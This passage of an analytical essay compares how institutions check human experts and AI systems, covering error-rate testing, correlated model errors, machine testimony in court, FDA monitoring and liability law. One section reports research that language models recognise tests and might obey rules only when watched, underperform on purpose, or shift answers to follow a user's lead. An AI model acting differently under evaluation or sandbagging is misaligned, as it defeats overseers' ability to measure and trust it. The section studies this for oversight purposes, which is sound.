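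Hill makes the same point about discrimination. People are racist in fairly predictable ways, but an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and new ways to hide it. A lending system might disadvantage one ethnic group through a combination of phone model and shopping hours that no auditor would think to check. Hill concludes that what matters is how stable, uniform and safe a decision-maker's hidden processes are, and that people do better than AI on all three. If strange new kinds of people appeared as quickly as new kinds of AI, he would not trust them with decisions either.

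Human judgment is less uniform than this suggests. For example, when radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked at a glance, their ratings agreed only weakly. But Hill's main point still holds, because institutions have had a long time to learn how tired, biased or careless people go wrong.

Hill's argument supports transparency through process explanations that reveal danger. He thinks a plausible reason invented afterwards could hide the processes that ought to alarm people, so it would not reassure him. He also allows that the case for treating AI differently might disappear for a single kind of system that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. But current developers often replace their models within months.

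### Do people live up to their reasons?

Peters defends human explanations in a different way, arguing that people who give a reason for a decision commit themselves to acting on it in future. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires somebody with equally little. Even if her stated reason was false, it can become true of her later decisions. A program that explains another program's output has no such effect, because it doesn't change how the other program works.

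Choice blindness experiments offer some support. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement and then received false feedback that they had taken the opposite view. Many did not notice, and gave reasons for an opinion they had not expressed. Their attitudes changed, and the change was still detectable a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

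This makes human explanations more useful as promises, but it does not help the person the recruiter has already rejected. Their usefulness also depends on somebody noticing when the promise is broken. Dhami needed records of hundreds of decisions to show that English magistrates' stated reasons were a poor guide to what they did. Peters acknowledges that people do not always live up to their reasons, and expects human explanations to be most reliable where colleagues check one another.

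The comparison is also less clear for current language models, which can produce both the decision and the reasons. If a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may influence its decision. But the model may not apply the same principle in a new conversation, as GPT-5.2's inconsistent answers about the swerving car showed.

Peters adds that an expert's intuition may have begun as explicit reasoning that years of practice made automatic. This probably describes much medical training, but not every skill. The untrained people who learned to sense cancer in mammograms had only practice and feedback, which is much closer to how a neural network learns.

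Strahovnik, in *Transparency of AI Systems and Human Judgement*, agrees that people and AI should meet the same standard, but thinks Zerilli and colleagues set it too low. In his view, people respond to many reasons they do not consciously consider at the time, and can spell out some of them afterwards. The neonatal nurses who eventually described the signs of infection seem to be an example. A bank that followed this model would trace which of its network's final neurons had set off which others, rather than just fitting a simple rule to the network's decisions. This would be a stricter test than any person has to pass, because nobody can check whether a nurse has remembered her real reasons or invented plausible ones.

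### A good reason or the real one

In 2026 the philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued that people who want fair decisions that they can challenge should ask for what they call justifiability, an account of why the decision is correct, rather than openness about a system's inner workings. They imagine a second AI system that argues for the first one's recommendation, even if the first one reached it in some other way.

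In their main example, an AI system advises against chemotherapy for Dave, who has advanced cancer. His doctor disagrees, because the treatment might give Dave a few more years. The system relied partly on Dave's ethnicity, which in its data was associated with several relevant facts. If Dave learned only this, he might reject the advice. It would help him more to hear that chemotherapy would probably take away his enjoyment of food, which he cares about more than almost anything else.

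Muralidharan and Savulescu use a loan example to discuss fairness. A bank's system refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, on the ground that it is below 720, but refuses similar white applicants only below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. They say an auditor could expose the bias by comparing the reasons given to different applicants, without looking inside the system. They are right, but the applicant sees only her own refusal, so she depends on someone else to make the comparison.

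A system that can argue for any answer may argue well for wrong ones. Muralidharan and Savulescu expect arguments for wrong answers to contain mistakes that an expert can often notice. They compare a system that is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons with one that is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. When the two disagree, they say, the weaker system's argument may sometimes justify following it. But if the question has only two answers and the systems' errors are independent, the stronger system will be right in about 96% of disagreements. A doctor who finds the weaker system's argument convincing should then prefer its answer only if such arguments are at least about 25 times as likely to convince her when the answer is right as when it is wrong. It would take testing to show that doctors can tell good arguments from bad ones that well.

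### Accuracy, challenge and respect

People who demand an explanation may want to know that a decision is accurate, to be able to contest it, or to be treated with respect, and each of these aims calls for a different response.

Institutions have learned most about how accurate human experts are by testing them, as in the black-box studies of fingerprint examiners. London made a similar argument for medical AI. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks that even in science it may be too demanding to require full transparency before trusting an AI system's output, since conclusions drawn from evidence always carry some risk of error. On accuracy, the human precedents support Zerilli and colleagues' suggestion to check performance regularly in sensitive uses such as parole and medical screening, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. Hill's worry is a reason to test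 AI on a wider range of cases, but not to accept an explanation instead of a test.

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what to dispute. When the decision-maker is an English judge or an American agency, a justification is usually enough, as Muralidharan and Savulescu would expect. It is not enough when the law forbids a particular motive. For example, a lawyer may not remove a juror because of race. Courts have little but the lawyer's word to go on in such a case, but they could order someone to rerun an AI system with the person's race changed. A stricter demand on AI is reasonable here, because courts would want the same kind of evidence from the lawyer if they could get it.

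Precedents are less useful for settling whether an unexplained decision respects the person it affects. Muralidharan and Savulescu note that a prisoner refused parole would not be satisfied to hear that a very reliable psychiatrist had predicted another crime. The prisoner would want to know how that could be true of them. David Gray Grant and colleagues argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can break this duty.

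Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, goes further and argues that in some high-stakes cases, such as a life sentence or the refusal of life-saving treatment, a person has a right to have another human being decide. The decision-maker should understand what the decision means for that particular person's life, communicate it and take responsibility for it. Susienka thinks this matters even if an AI system would reach the same answer and could explain it. Having a human approve the system's recommendation may not be enough, because people under pressure to work quickly will seldom overrule it.

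Susienka also objects that statistics treat people as members of a group instead of as individuals. Human experts do this too, since a doctor's prognosis for one patient relies on what happened to others. If a human judge makes more mistakes than the system would, choosing the judge in order to treat people as individuals means that some people will spend time in prison because of those extra mistakes.

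The human precedents partly support Susienka. Many people value a jury's verdict as the judgment of fellow citizens, even though jurors seldom explain it. If a defendant is owed the judgment of another person, an AI system cannot provide it by explaining itself better.

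## Which checks on human experts also work on AI?

Unless someone is entitled to a human decision, an institution can check an AI system much as it checks a radiologist or a fingerprint examiner. It can count errors, get a second opinion, ask the system questions and monitor its results. None of these checks requires an explanation of how the system works, but some work better on AI than on people, and some work less well.

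### How many cases a test needs

Black-box studies of people are small because people work slowly and get tired. The examiners in the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study judged about 100 pairs each. An AI system can work through thousands of cases without tiring, and testers can run many copies at once.

This matters most when errors are rare. Suppose that a system gets every one of n test cases right. Its true error rate could still be above zero, since a system that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases will usually get through 100 without any. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

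(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who finds no errors in 3,000 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single error in those cases would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and the tester would need roughly 4,750 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

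Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. It gives an upper limit on how common the side effect could be, not an estimate of how common it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, if an AI system answers all thirty test questions correctly, the rule puts the upper limit on its error rate at almost 10%, even if the system never makes mistakes.

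A radiologist who read the American legal minimum of 480 examinations a year would take more than six years to read 3,000. An AI system is much faster, so the main difficulty is finding enough cases with known answers. A test for a particular error can count only the cases in which that error is possible. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 cancers, a system would have to catch about 300 cancers in a row. If three women in every 1,000 have cancer, finding 300 cases would require the mammograms of about 100,000 women.

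### When a perfect score is misleading

The 3/n rule works only if future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 3,000 scans without finding an error, then buys a new scanner that produces a tenth of the hospital's images. If the system gets 5% of the new images wrong, its overall error rate will be at least 5 in 1,000, five times the limit of 1 in 1,000 calculated from the test. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* lists new scanners among the changes that can affect a system's performance, along with changes in how common a disease is and in how a hospital works.

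The original test may also have included too few cases of some kinds. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients were children, and the system made no errors on them, the test shows only that its error rate for children is probably below about 5%.

Updates cause a different problem, because an old version's record is weak evidence about a new one. The developer can run the new version on the same 3,000 cases, but if they keep adjusting the system until it passes, a perfect score no longer shows how well it does on other cases. A version can also pass by luck. If a developer tries 20 versions that each average one mistake per 1,000 cases, at least one will probably get all 3,000 right.

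A system's training data may also include the test. Developers train language models on huge amounts of published text, which can contain test questions and their answers. If 2,000 of the 3,000 questions were in the training data, only the other 1,000 would be useful evidence, and the limit would rise to 3 in 1,000. Testers can avoid this by writing new questions or using private records. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a test of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training set and the final test.

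Even with new cases, testers must be able to recognise a mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns researchers who found no harmful effects to ask how thoroughly they looked. If the doctors who supplied a test's "right" answers shared the system's blind spots, the test would count some of the system's errors as successes.

### Models that recognise a test

The Houston laboratory hides made-up cases among real ones so that examiners will treat them normally. Software that only scores mammograms hardly needs this precaution, because it receives the same kind of image in a test as in a clinic. A language model may get more clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or a chance to break a rule that seems too convenient.

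Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models whether records of conversations came from tests or real use. All 12 did much better than guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that researchers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it studied.

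A fingerprint examiner who recognises a test may take more care, but a language model that recognises one might follow its developer's rules in the test and break them elsewhere. Li and colleagues point out that it might also do badly on purpose, or misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real. The results could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

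It is less clear how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision was reasonable because the evaluator could not rule out that the model had changed its behaviour.

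Researchers have one remedy they could not use on people, which is to alter a model's internal activity during a test. In an experiment described in the same paper, they did this to a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, and it then behaved as it did with real users. Outside testers often lack the access this requires, but they can still copy Houston's method. A bank could mix old applications from people whose repayment history it knows with the day's new ones. This would work well for measuring accuracy, but not for finding out whether a model would do something dangerous, because a realistic test might require giving it a real opportunity to do it.

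### When two AI systems make the same mistake

Double reading helps only when the second reader catches what the first one missed. Suppose that two readers each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In practice, some cancers are harder for everyone to see. If each reader misses a share m of cancers, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is:

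m² + r × m(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of cancers. Of every 20 cancers the first reader misses, the second catches eight, compared with 16 when their misses are independent. Running an identical copy of an AI system as the second reader would help even less, because it would usually make the same mistakes.

Choosing systems from different companies is only a partial solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second dataset, which had 349 models and questions with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models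 tended to share more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages measure how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models get the same question wrong, so they are not the correlation in the formula above. Some questions may also have had a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which could mislead people too. The study therefore does not show that two AI models are less independent than two radiologists who trained at the same hospital.

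Two newer studies suggest that AI models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote often went to a different answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got six of 46 science questions wrong. Models from the two companies sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though the sample was small.

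Shared errors also affect testing, because developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a marking model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the marking model counted it as correct.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with only about 0.3% if every firm had chosen interviewees at random. Part of the difference may be fair, since good recruiters working separately would also reject the same unqualified people. But an applicant whom one model underrates has less chance of a better result at another firm.

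A person may be a better second reader for an AI system than another AI. In the face-comparison experiment, combining the best algorithm with one human examiner worked better than combining two examiners. A hospital can test whether this holds for its own work by giving old cases to several pairs of readers, human or AI, and choosing the pair that together misses the fewest.

### Asking again with one fact changed

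A lawyer can ask a human expert whether a different fact would have changed her opinion, but the expert can only guess. With an AI system, the lawyer can change the fact and see whether the output changes.

Suppose an AI system reads a patient's records and concludes that a doctor negligently missed a tumour. The records also mention that the patient later died of cancer. The doctor's lawyers could delete the mention of the death and run the system again. If it no longer found negligence, its first opinion depended on hindsight. A human expert who had read about the death could not forget it, though the lawyers could hire a second expert who had never been told.

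Language models' answers vary between runs, so running each version once may not be enough. If the system found negligence in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 30 of 100 without it, the sentence clearly mattered. If the counts were 90 and 88, it probably made little difference in this case. The lawyers would also need to keep the altered records realistic. If they removed the death but left in a letter of condolence to the family, the system could still infer the death.

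### Roth's proposals for machine witnesses

In 2017, Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who later testified about Rule 707, proposed giving lawyers this kind of access. In *Machine Testimony*, she argued that courts should treat some machines as sources whose credibility needs testing. Human witnesses may lie, speak unclearly, forget or misperceive. A machine does not lie in the human sense, but its design may lead it to give false or ambiguous results, or to analyse an event wrongly. Roth opposed excluding all such evidence, because machines can also reduce human bias. Her proposals were meant to give jurors enough information to judge the evidence.

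Before a trial, the other side would be able to run the machine with different assumptions. In a DNA case, for example, the prosecution's software might assume that a sample came from three people, and the defence could rerun it assuming four. Roth compared this to asking an expert a hypothetical question. She thought it might be as important as reading the source code.

The side using the machine might also have to disclose the machine's earlier results. American prosecutors already have to hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses. Without a similar rule for machines, they could run a program ten times and show the jury only the most damaging result. Roth also mentions fingerprint searches. The computer lists several close matches, but officials generally refuse to show the defence the ones they rejected. In a case like Brandon Mayfield's, those other matches might help the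 defence point to somebody else.

An expert who examined the code of a breath-alcohol tester used in New Jersey counted 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. A court still allowed the results, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any reading had been wrong, but the state's supreme court required changes to the program. Roth suggested requiring developers to follow the software industry's standards for design and testing before anyone used their programs in court. She also wanted lawyers to be able to question a machine's credibility at trial, for example by pointing to inconsistent results or a programmer's financial interest. For systems that can answer questions, she thought courts might eventually allow questioning in front of the jury.

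Roth did not think error-rate tests were enough. Developers often test software under easier conditions than those in real cases, and police may use DNA software on the samples that human analysts find too difficult. Some outputs have no known right answer. A tester can check whether a program wrongly links an innocent person to a sample, but not whether the evidence is "a million times" more likely if the suspect contributed to it. Courts elsewhere had accepted both TrueAllele and STRmix, but the two programs gave different results in a New York case, *People v. Hillary*, and their overall track records could not show which was right about that sample.

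### Restricted access and leading questions

These checks depend on access to the machine. When Roth wrote her article, TrueAllele's developer let defendants use the program only for a limited time, under restrictions and without the source code. In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026, she reported that some developers refused to sell research licences to independent researchers outside police laboratories, and that others demanded the power to stop researchers from publishing their results. She asked that judges consider such restrictions when deciding whether a program was reliable. This would give developers a reason to allow testing without forcing them to publish their code.

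Another witness, the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone, argued that access would not replace cross-examination. Even if a machine is generally reliable, she wrote, nobody can ask it which information it prioritized or which alternatives it rejected. A lawyer can partly answer the first question by removing a piece of information, rerunning the machine and seeing whether the result changes. Rerunning it helps less with the second question, because a machine may never have considered alternatives in the way a person does. Welton (2024) argues against judges who think confronting a machine is impossible or impractical, and proposes matching the method of questioning to the kind of machine.

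Language models can answer a lawyer's questions directly, but their answers may depend on how the lawyer asks. In the hint experiments, a user's stated opinion could change a model's answer. If a lawyer wrote, "Surely the doctor did nothing wrong?" and the model withdrew its finding of negligence, the jury would learn little about the doctor, because the model might have found a flaw in its earlier answer or simply followed the lawyer's lead.

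The lawyers can test for this too. They can give the model the same facts in separate conversations, worded in one to favour the doctor and in the other to favour the patient. If the model's conclusion changes with the wording, neither side should rely on it. Human experts may also lean towards the side that pays them, but a court cannot have the same expert assess the case afresh for each side. The lawyers would still have to disclose all their runs, because otherwise each could keep trying different wordings until one produced the conclusion they wanted.

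### Monitoring medical AI after approval

American clinics must audit their radiologists every year, but the rules for medical AI rely more on checks before a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally assesses a medical device once and expects it to stay much the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change usually has to apply again.

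Since 2022, American law has let manufacturers get some changes to medical devices approved in advance by submitting a plan that describes which changes they expect to make and how they will test them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI. Fibresolve's developers used such a plan when they updated its diagnostic system. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the developers had to check that it was no worse for particular groups of patients. Radiologists are checked less strictly, since they do not have to pass a new test whenever they change how they read a scan.

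In the European Union, an update may require a whole new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that manufacturers therefore often sell systems that do not change. The reform would allow plans similar to the American ones, but only for changes that the manufacturer can predict when applying.

A system that is kept unchanged can still become less accurate, because the hospital and its patients may change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot detect a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss produces no single event that must be reported. A hospital could look for cancers that an AI system missed by checking later cancer registrations, as the NHS does for its breast-screening readers.

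*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends that a monitoring plan specify what to measure, which groups of patients to examine separately, how many cases are needed and what to do if performance falls. It suggests monthly reviews for routine monitoring, but one hospital would learn very little about a rare disease in a month. Suppose a system's sensitivity for cancer drops from 80% to 75%. A hospital with 30 cancers a year would expect to miss 7.5 instead of six, which could easily be chance. If 100 such hospitals used the same version and pooled their results, they would expect to miss 750 instead of 600, far too large a difference to be chance. Nobody can pool results this way for one radiologist. To do it for an AI system, hospitals would have to record which version they used and find out what happened to the patients.

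American regulators are still working out how to organise this. The FDA has yet to finalise its January 2025 advice on managing AI devices throughout their use, but has made this a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Yesil wrote in December 2026 that regulators had no central way to track more than 1,600 authorised AI devices after hospitals started using them (*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). The FDA has now hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop a monitoring system.

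Systems that generate text may need different rules, because they can answer a much wider range of questions than software that scores a scan. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some people have suggested regulating these systems more like doctors than like equipment. In August, the FDA asked the public how it should assess them before approval and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

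## Which checks work only because the expert is a person?

Regulating an AI system like a doctor would take more than tests. Doctors testify under oath, can be sued for negligence, and can lose their licence and reputation. These checks depend on the expert having something to lose. An AI system has no money, career or freedom, so a court or hospital that wants the same protection must get it from the people who build and use the system. How much protection needs replacing depends on how well the checks work on human experts.

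### Oaths

A witness who knowingly lies under oath can go to prison, but the threat of prison doesn't prevent sincere mistakes. Jennifer Thompson was under oath and sincere when she told the jury she was sure of her identification of Ronald Cotton, but she was mistaken.

Oaths seem to reduce lying. In an experiment published in 2019, Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues let people earn more money by sending someone false information. When the instructions called this a lie, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth lied about half as often as people who had not. The effect was weaker when the instructions used neutral wording. Nobody faced punishment for breaking the oath, so the experiment does not show how much the threat of prison adds.

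A language model can recite an oath, but no court can punish it for perjury. The people who build and use it can still swear to what they did. An analyst could testify to which version of a program she ran, with what settings and how many times, and a developer's chief scientist could swear that the company had disclosed every test result. Such oaths would discourage people from lying about the system, but only testing can show how often its outputs are wrong.

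### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve care?

A doctor who loses a malpractice case owes the patient damages, though an insurer usually pays. In theory, the threat of being sued makes doctors more careful, but the evidence for this is weak. *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine*, a 2022 review, cites many studies in which a higher risk of being sued was not significantly associated with better care.

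One likely reason is that lawsuits miss most mistakes. Harvard researchers who examined patients' records from New York hospitals in 1984 identified 280 people injured by negligent treatment, only eight of whom had filed a malpractice claim. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* adds that many invalid claims succeed. Doctors' fear of lawsuits also depends little on the actual risk. According to *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, 68% of doctors in the five riskiest American states said they practised defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. In the five least risky states, 64% said so.

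But comparing states can mislead. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* points out that poor care may itself lead a state to change its liability laws. The US military allowed a better comparison, because serving personnel could not sue over treatment in military hospitals but their families could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in 2019 that military hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health.

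Some evidence points the other way. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reported that preventable complications became more common in hospitals after five states capped malpractice damages. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability*, a study of surgery for shoulder fractures, compared the effects of extra surgery in states where doctors faced less and more pressure from lawsuits. In the low-pressure states, each additional percentage point of patients who had surgery came with 0.32 points more successful treatments but also 0.21 points more deaths. Surgeons who feared lawsuits less may have operated on frailer patients, helping some and killing others.

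Hospitals that replace a doctor's judgment with an AI system's may lose less deterrence than they expect. They would still need someone to compensate injured patients, and a company can do that. A company that pays for its system's errors also has a reason to look for them, and it can correct every copy of the system at once.

### Licences and reputations

A medical board can stop a dangerous doctor from practising. This could prevent a lot of harm, because David Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. But in a later study by the same group, more than 90% of doctors with at least five paid claims were still practising. Some were probably good doctors in risky specialties, but boards still seem to seldom use their power to stop doctors from practising.

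A regulator can withdraw its approval of an AI system, which would remove every copy from use on the same day. The system could not start again in another state, as a struck-off doctor might try to. But its developer could make small changes and sell it under a new name, so the regulator would need to treat the new version as untested. A hospital that had dismissed half its radiologists might be unable to read its scans after the withdrawal, so it would have a strong reason to oppose it.

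Reputation can improve performance too. Around 1990, New York began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery. Between 1989 and 1992 the rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41%. But David Dranove and colleagues later found signs that surgeons in New York, and in Pennsylvania, which published similar figures, had avoided the sickest patients and that those patients' health suffered as a result.

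Publishing the error rate of each version of an AI system would also put its developer's reputation at stake. But the developer could improve the figures as the surgeons apparently did, for example by having the system decline to read blurred scans. The published results would therefore have to include the cases the system declined, just as a fair account of firearms examiners includes their inconclusive answers.

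### What an examination can show

A medical licensing exam covers a small part of what a doctor does. Examiners can draw wider conclusions from it because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as psychologists have found since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. Examiners can also take many basic abilities for granted. Nobody tests whether a surgeon can tell the time, because anyone who passed the rest of the exam surely can.

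In 2014, John Norcini and colleagues tested whether doctors' scores on the American licensing exam predict patient deaths. They studied about 61,000 hospital stays for heart attacks or heart failure in Pennsylvania, all under foreign-trained doctors. Each additional point on the exam went with a 0.2% lower death rate, or about 4% for 20 points. Better-scoring doctors may have worked in better hospitals, but the result supports the exam as a rough guide. The exam is a poor guide to narrow skills, which can vary a good deal even in one person, as with Kahneman and Klein's auditors.

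AI abilities do not go together the way human ones do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two months later, 11 AI models took ClockBench, a test of reading pictures of clocks with hands. People got about 89% right, and the best model, from Google, got about 13%. That model was related to Google's Olympiad model but not the same, and newer models may read clocks much better. But no human mathematician that good would have failed the clock test, so an examiner relying on experience with people would not have thought to set it.

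Models can also pass an exam without having the skill it is supposed to measure. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of six language models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The researchers did not test doctors on the altered questions, and doctors might also have found them harder. But a doctor who knew why the original answer was right should usually be able to reject the wrong ones.

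A certificate for an AI system should therefore cover only the tasks it has been tested on. The tests should include tasks too easy for a human exam, such as noticing that a scan is upside down or belongs to a different patient.

### Predicting mistakes, and repeating them

Colleagues can often guess where a person will go wrong. A senior radiologist knows that a trainee at the end of a night shift may overlook a faint shadow, because she once worked those shifts herself. Hill's argument against treating AI like people rests on this familiarity, and there is some evidence that people misapply it to AI. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how seeing a language model answer one question changed people's expectations of how it would answer another. They then tested models on the questions people would trust them with. When mistakes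 had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse than less capable ones, because their successes had led people to trust them with questions that the models got wrong.

Users might learn a system's weaknesses through practice if they quickly found out when it was wrong, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require. But an update can change which cases the system gets wrong, and a radiologist who had learned to distrust the old version on dense breasts would have to start again. A developer could help by publishing a list of the mistakes each new version makes that the old one did not.

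Even a familiar mistake is more dangerous when every copy of a system makes it. Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on their own radiologist, and each radiologist has an independent 5% chance of being unable to recognise a certain rare cancer. On average, five hospitals will have the problem, and the chance that all 100 will is practically zero. If the hospitals instead share one AI system with the same 5% chance of this weakness, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no hospital has the problem and a 5% chance that they all do. In that case, a second opinion from another of these hospitals would not make a patient any safer. Another company's system might not help much either, because models from different companies often share errors.

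A flaw in an AI system might injure so many people before anyone noticed it that the developer could not afford to compensate them. Some American states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance so that injured patients can be paid, and regulators could require AI developers to carry liability insurance for the same reason.

### The responsibility gap

Developers may object that they should not have to pay for harm they could not foresee. Matthias made a version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave, so nobody can fairly be held morally responsible or liable for it. In Matthias's view, society must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional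 ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The usual reply is that developers and the organisations that deploy AI can be held responsible for it without predicting each output. A developer does not know which mammograms its system will misread, but it can measure the error rate, and it decides whether to sell the system anyway. A hospital decides whether to buy it and how much to rely on it. Dog owners cannot predict when their dog will bite, but in many places they must pay for the injury even if they were not careless. Employers also pay for many of their employees' mistakes.

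This reply works better for compensation than for blame. If a developer tested its system thoroughly and a hospital used it properly, perhaps nobody deserves blame when the system fails in a way no one had seen before. The same is true when a careful surgeon loses a patient. The family may still want someone to find out what happened, tell them and prevent it from happening again. The law can require a company to do this whether or not anyone was at fault.

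A large company can also leave it unclear which of its staff should have acted. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how an EU code for developers of general-purpose AI addresses this. Each developer must decide in advance who oversees the most serious risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that it is adequate. The developer must also give those people the money, staff and information they need.

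### European liability law

European law is mostly in line with the reply to Matthias. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It expressly counts software as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date.

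Many countries will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer of 2026 that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 had drafted legislation. The German parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December.

A person who sues must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which could be impossible with an opaque system. The directive therefore shifts some of the burden to the manufacturer, who must disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the person shows that a defect or its link to the harm is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer disproves it.

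Suppose an AI system misses a woman's breast cancer. Every reader of scans misses some cancers, so this alone would hardly make the system defective. The legal test is whether it provided the safety that a person is entitled to expect. If the developer's records showed that the system missed 20% of cancers overall but 50% of those on images from her hospital's type of scanner, she would have a strong argument that it was defective, and nobody would need to explain how the network reached its answer.

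Manufacturers can usually escape liability for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, but not if the cause is a software update under their control or their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might claim this defence for any flaw hidden in a neural network, but the claim should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the flaw, even if nobody could have found it by reading the weights. Finland does not allow this defence at all, according to Reed Smith.

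The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover other financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system cannot claim under the directive either.

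The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as a company's careless use of an AI system. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

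Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act relies on regulators and fines, and does not entitle an injured person to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive does, so the strongest case for a further law is to cover the harms that directive leaves out.

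### American cases

American courts have mostly applied older rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her argue that the app was a defective product, but only where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

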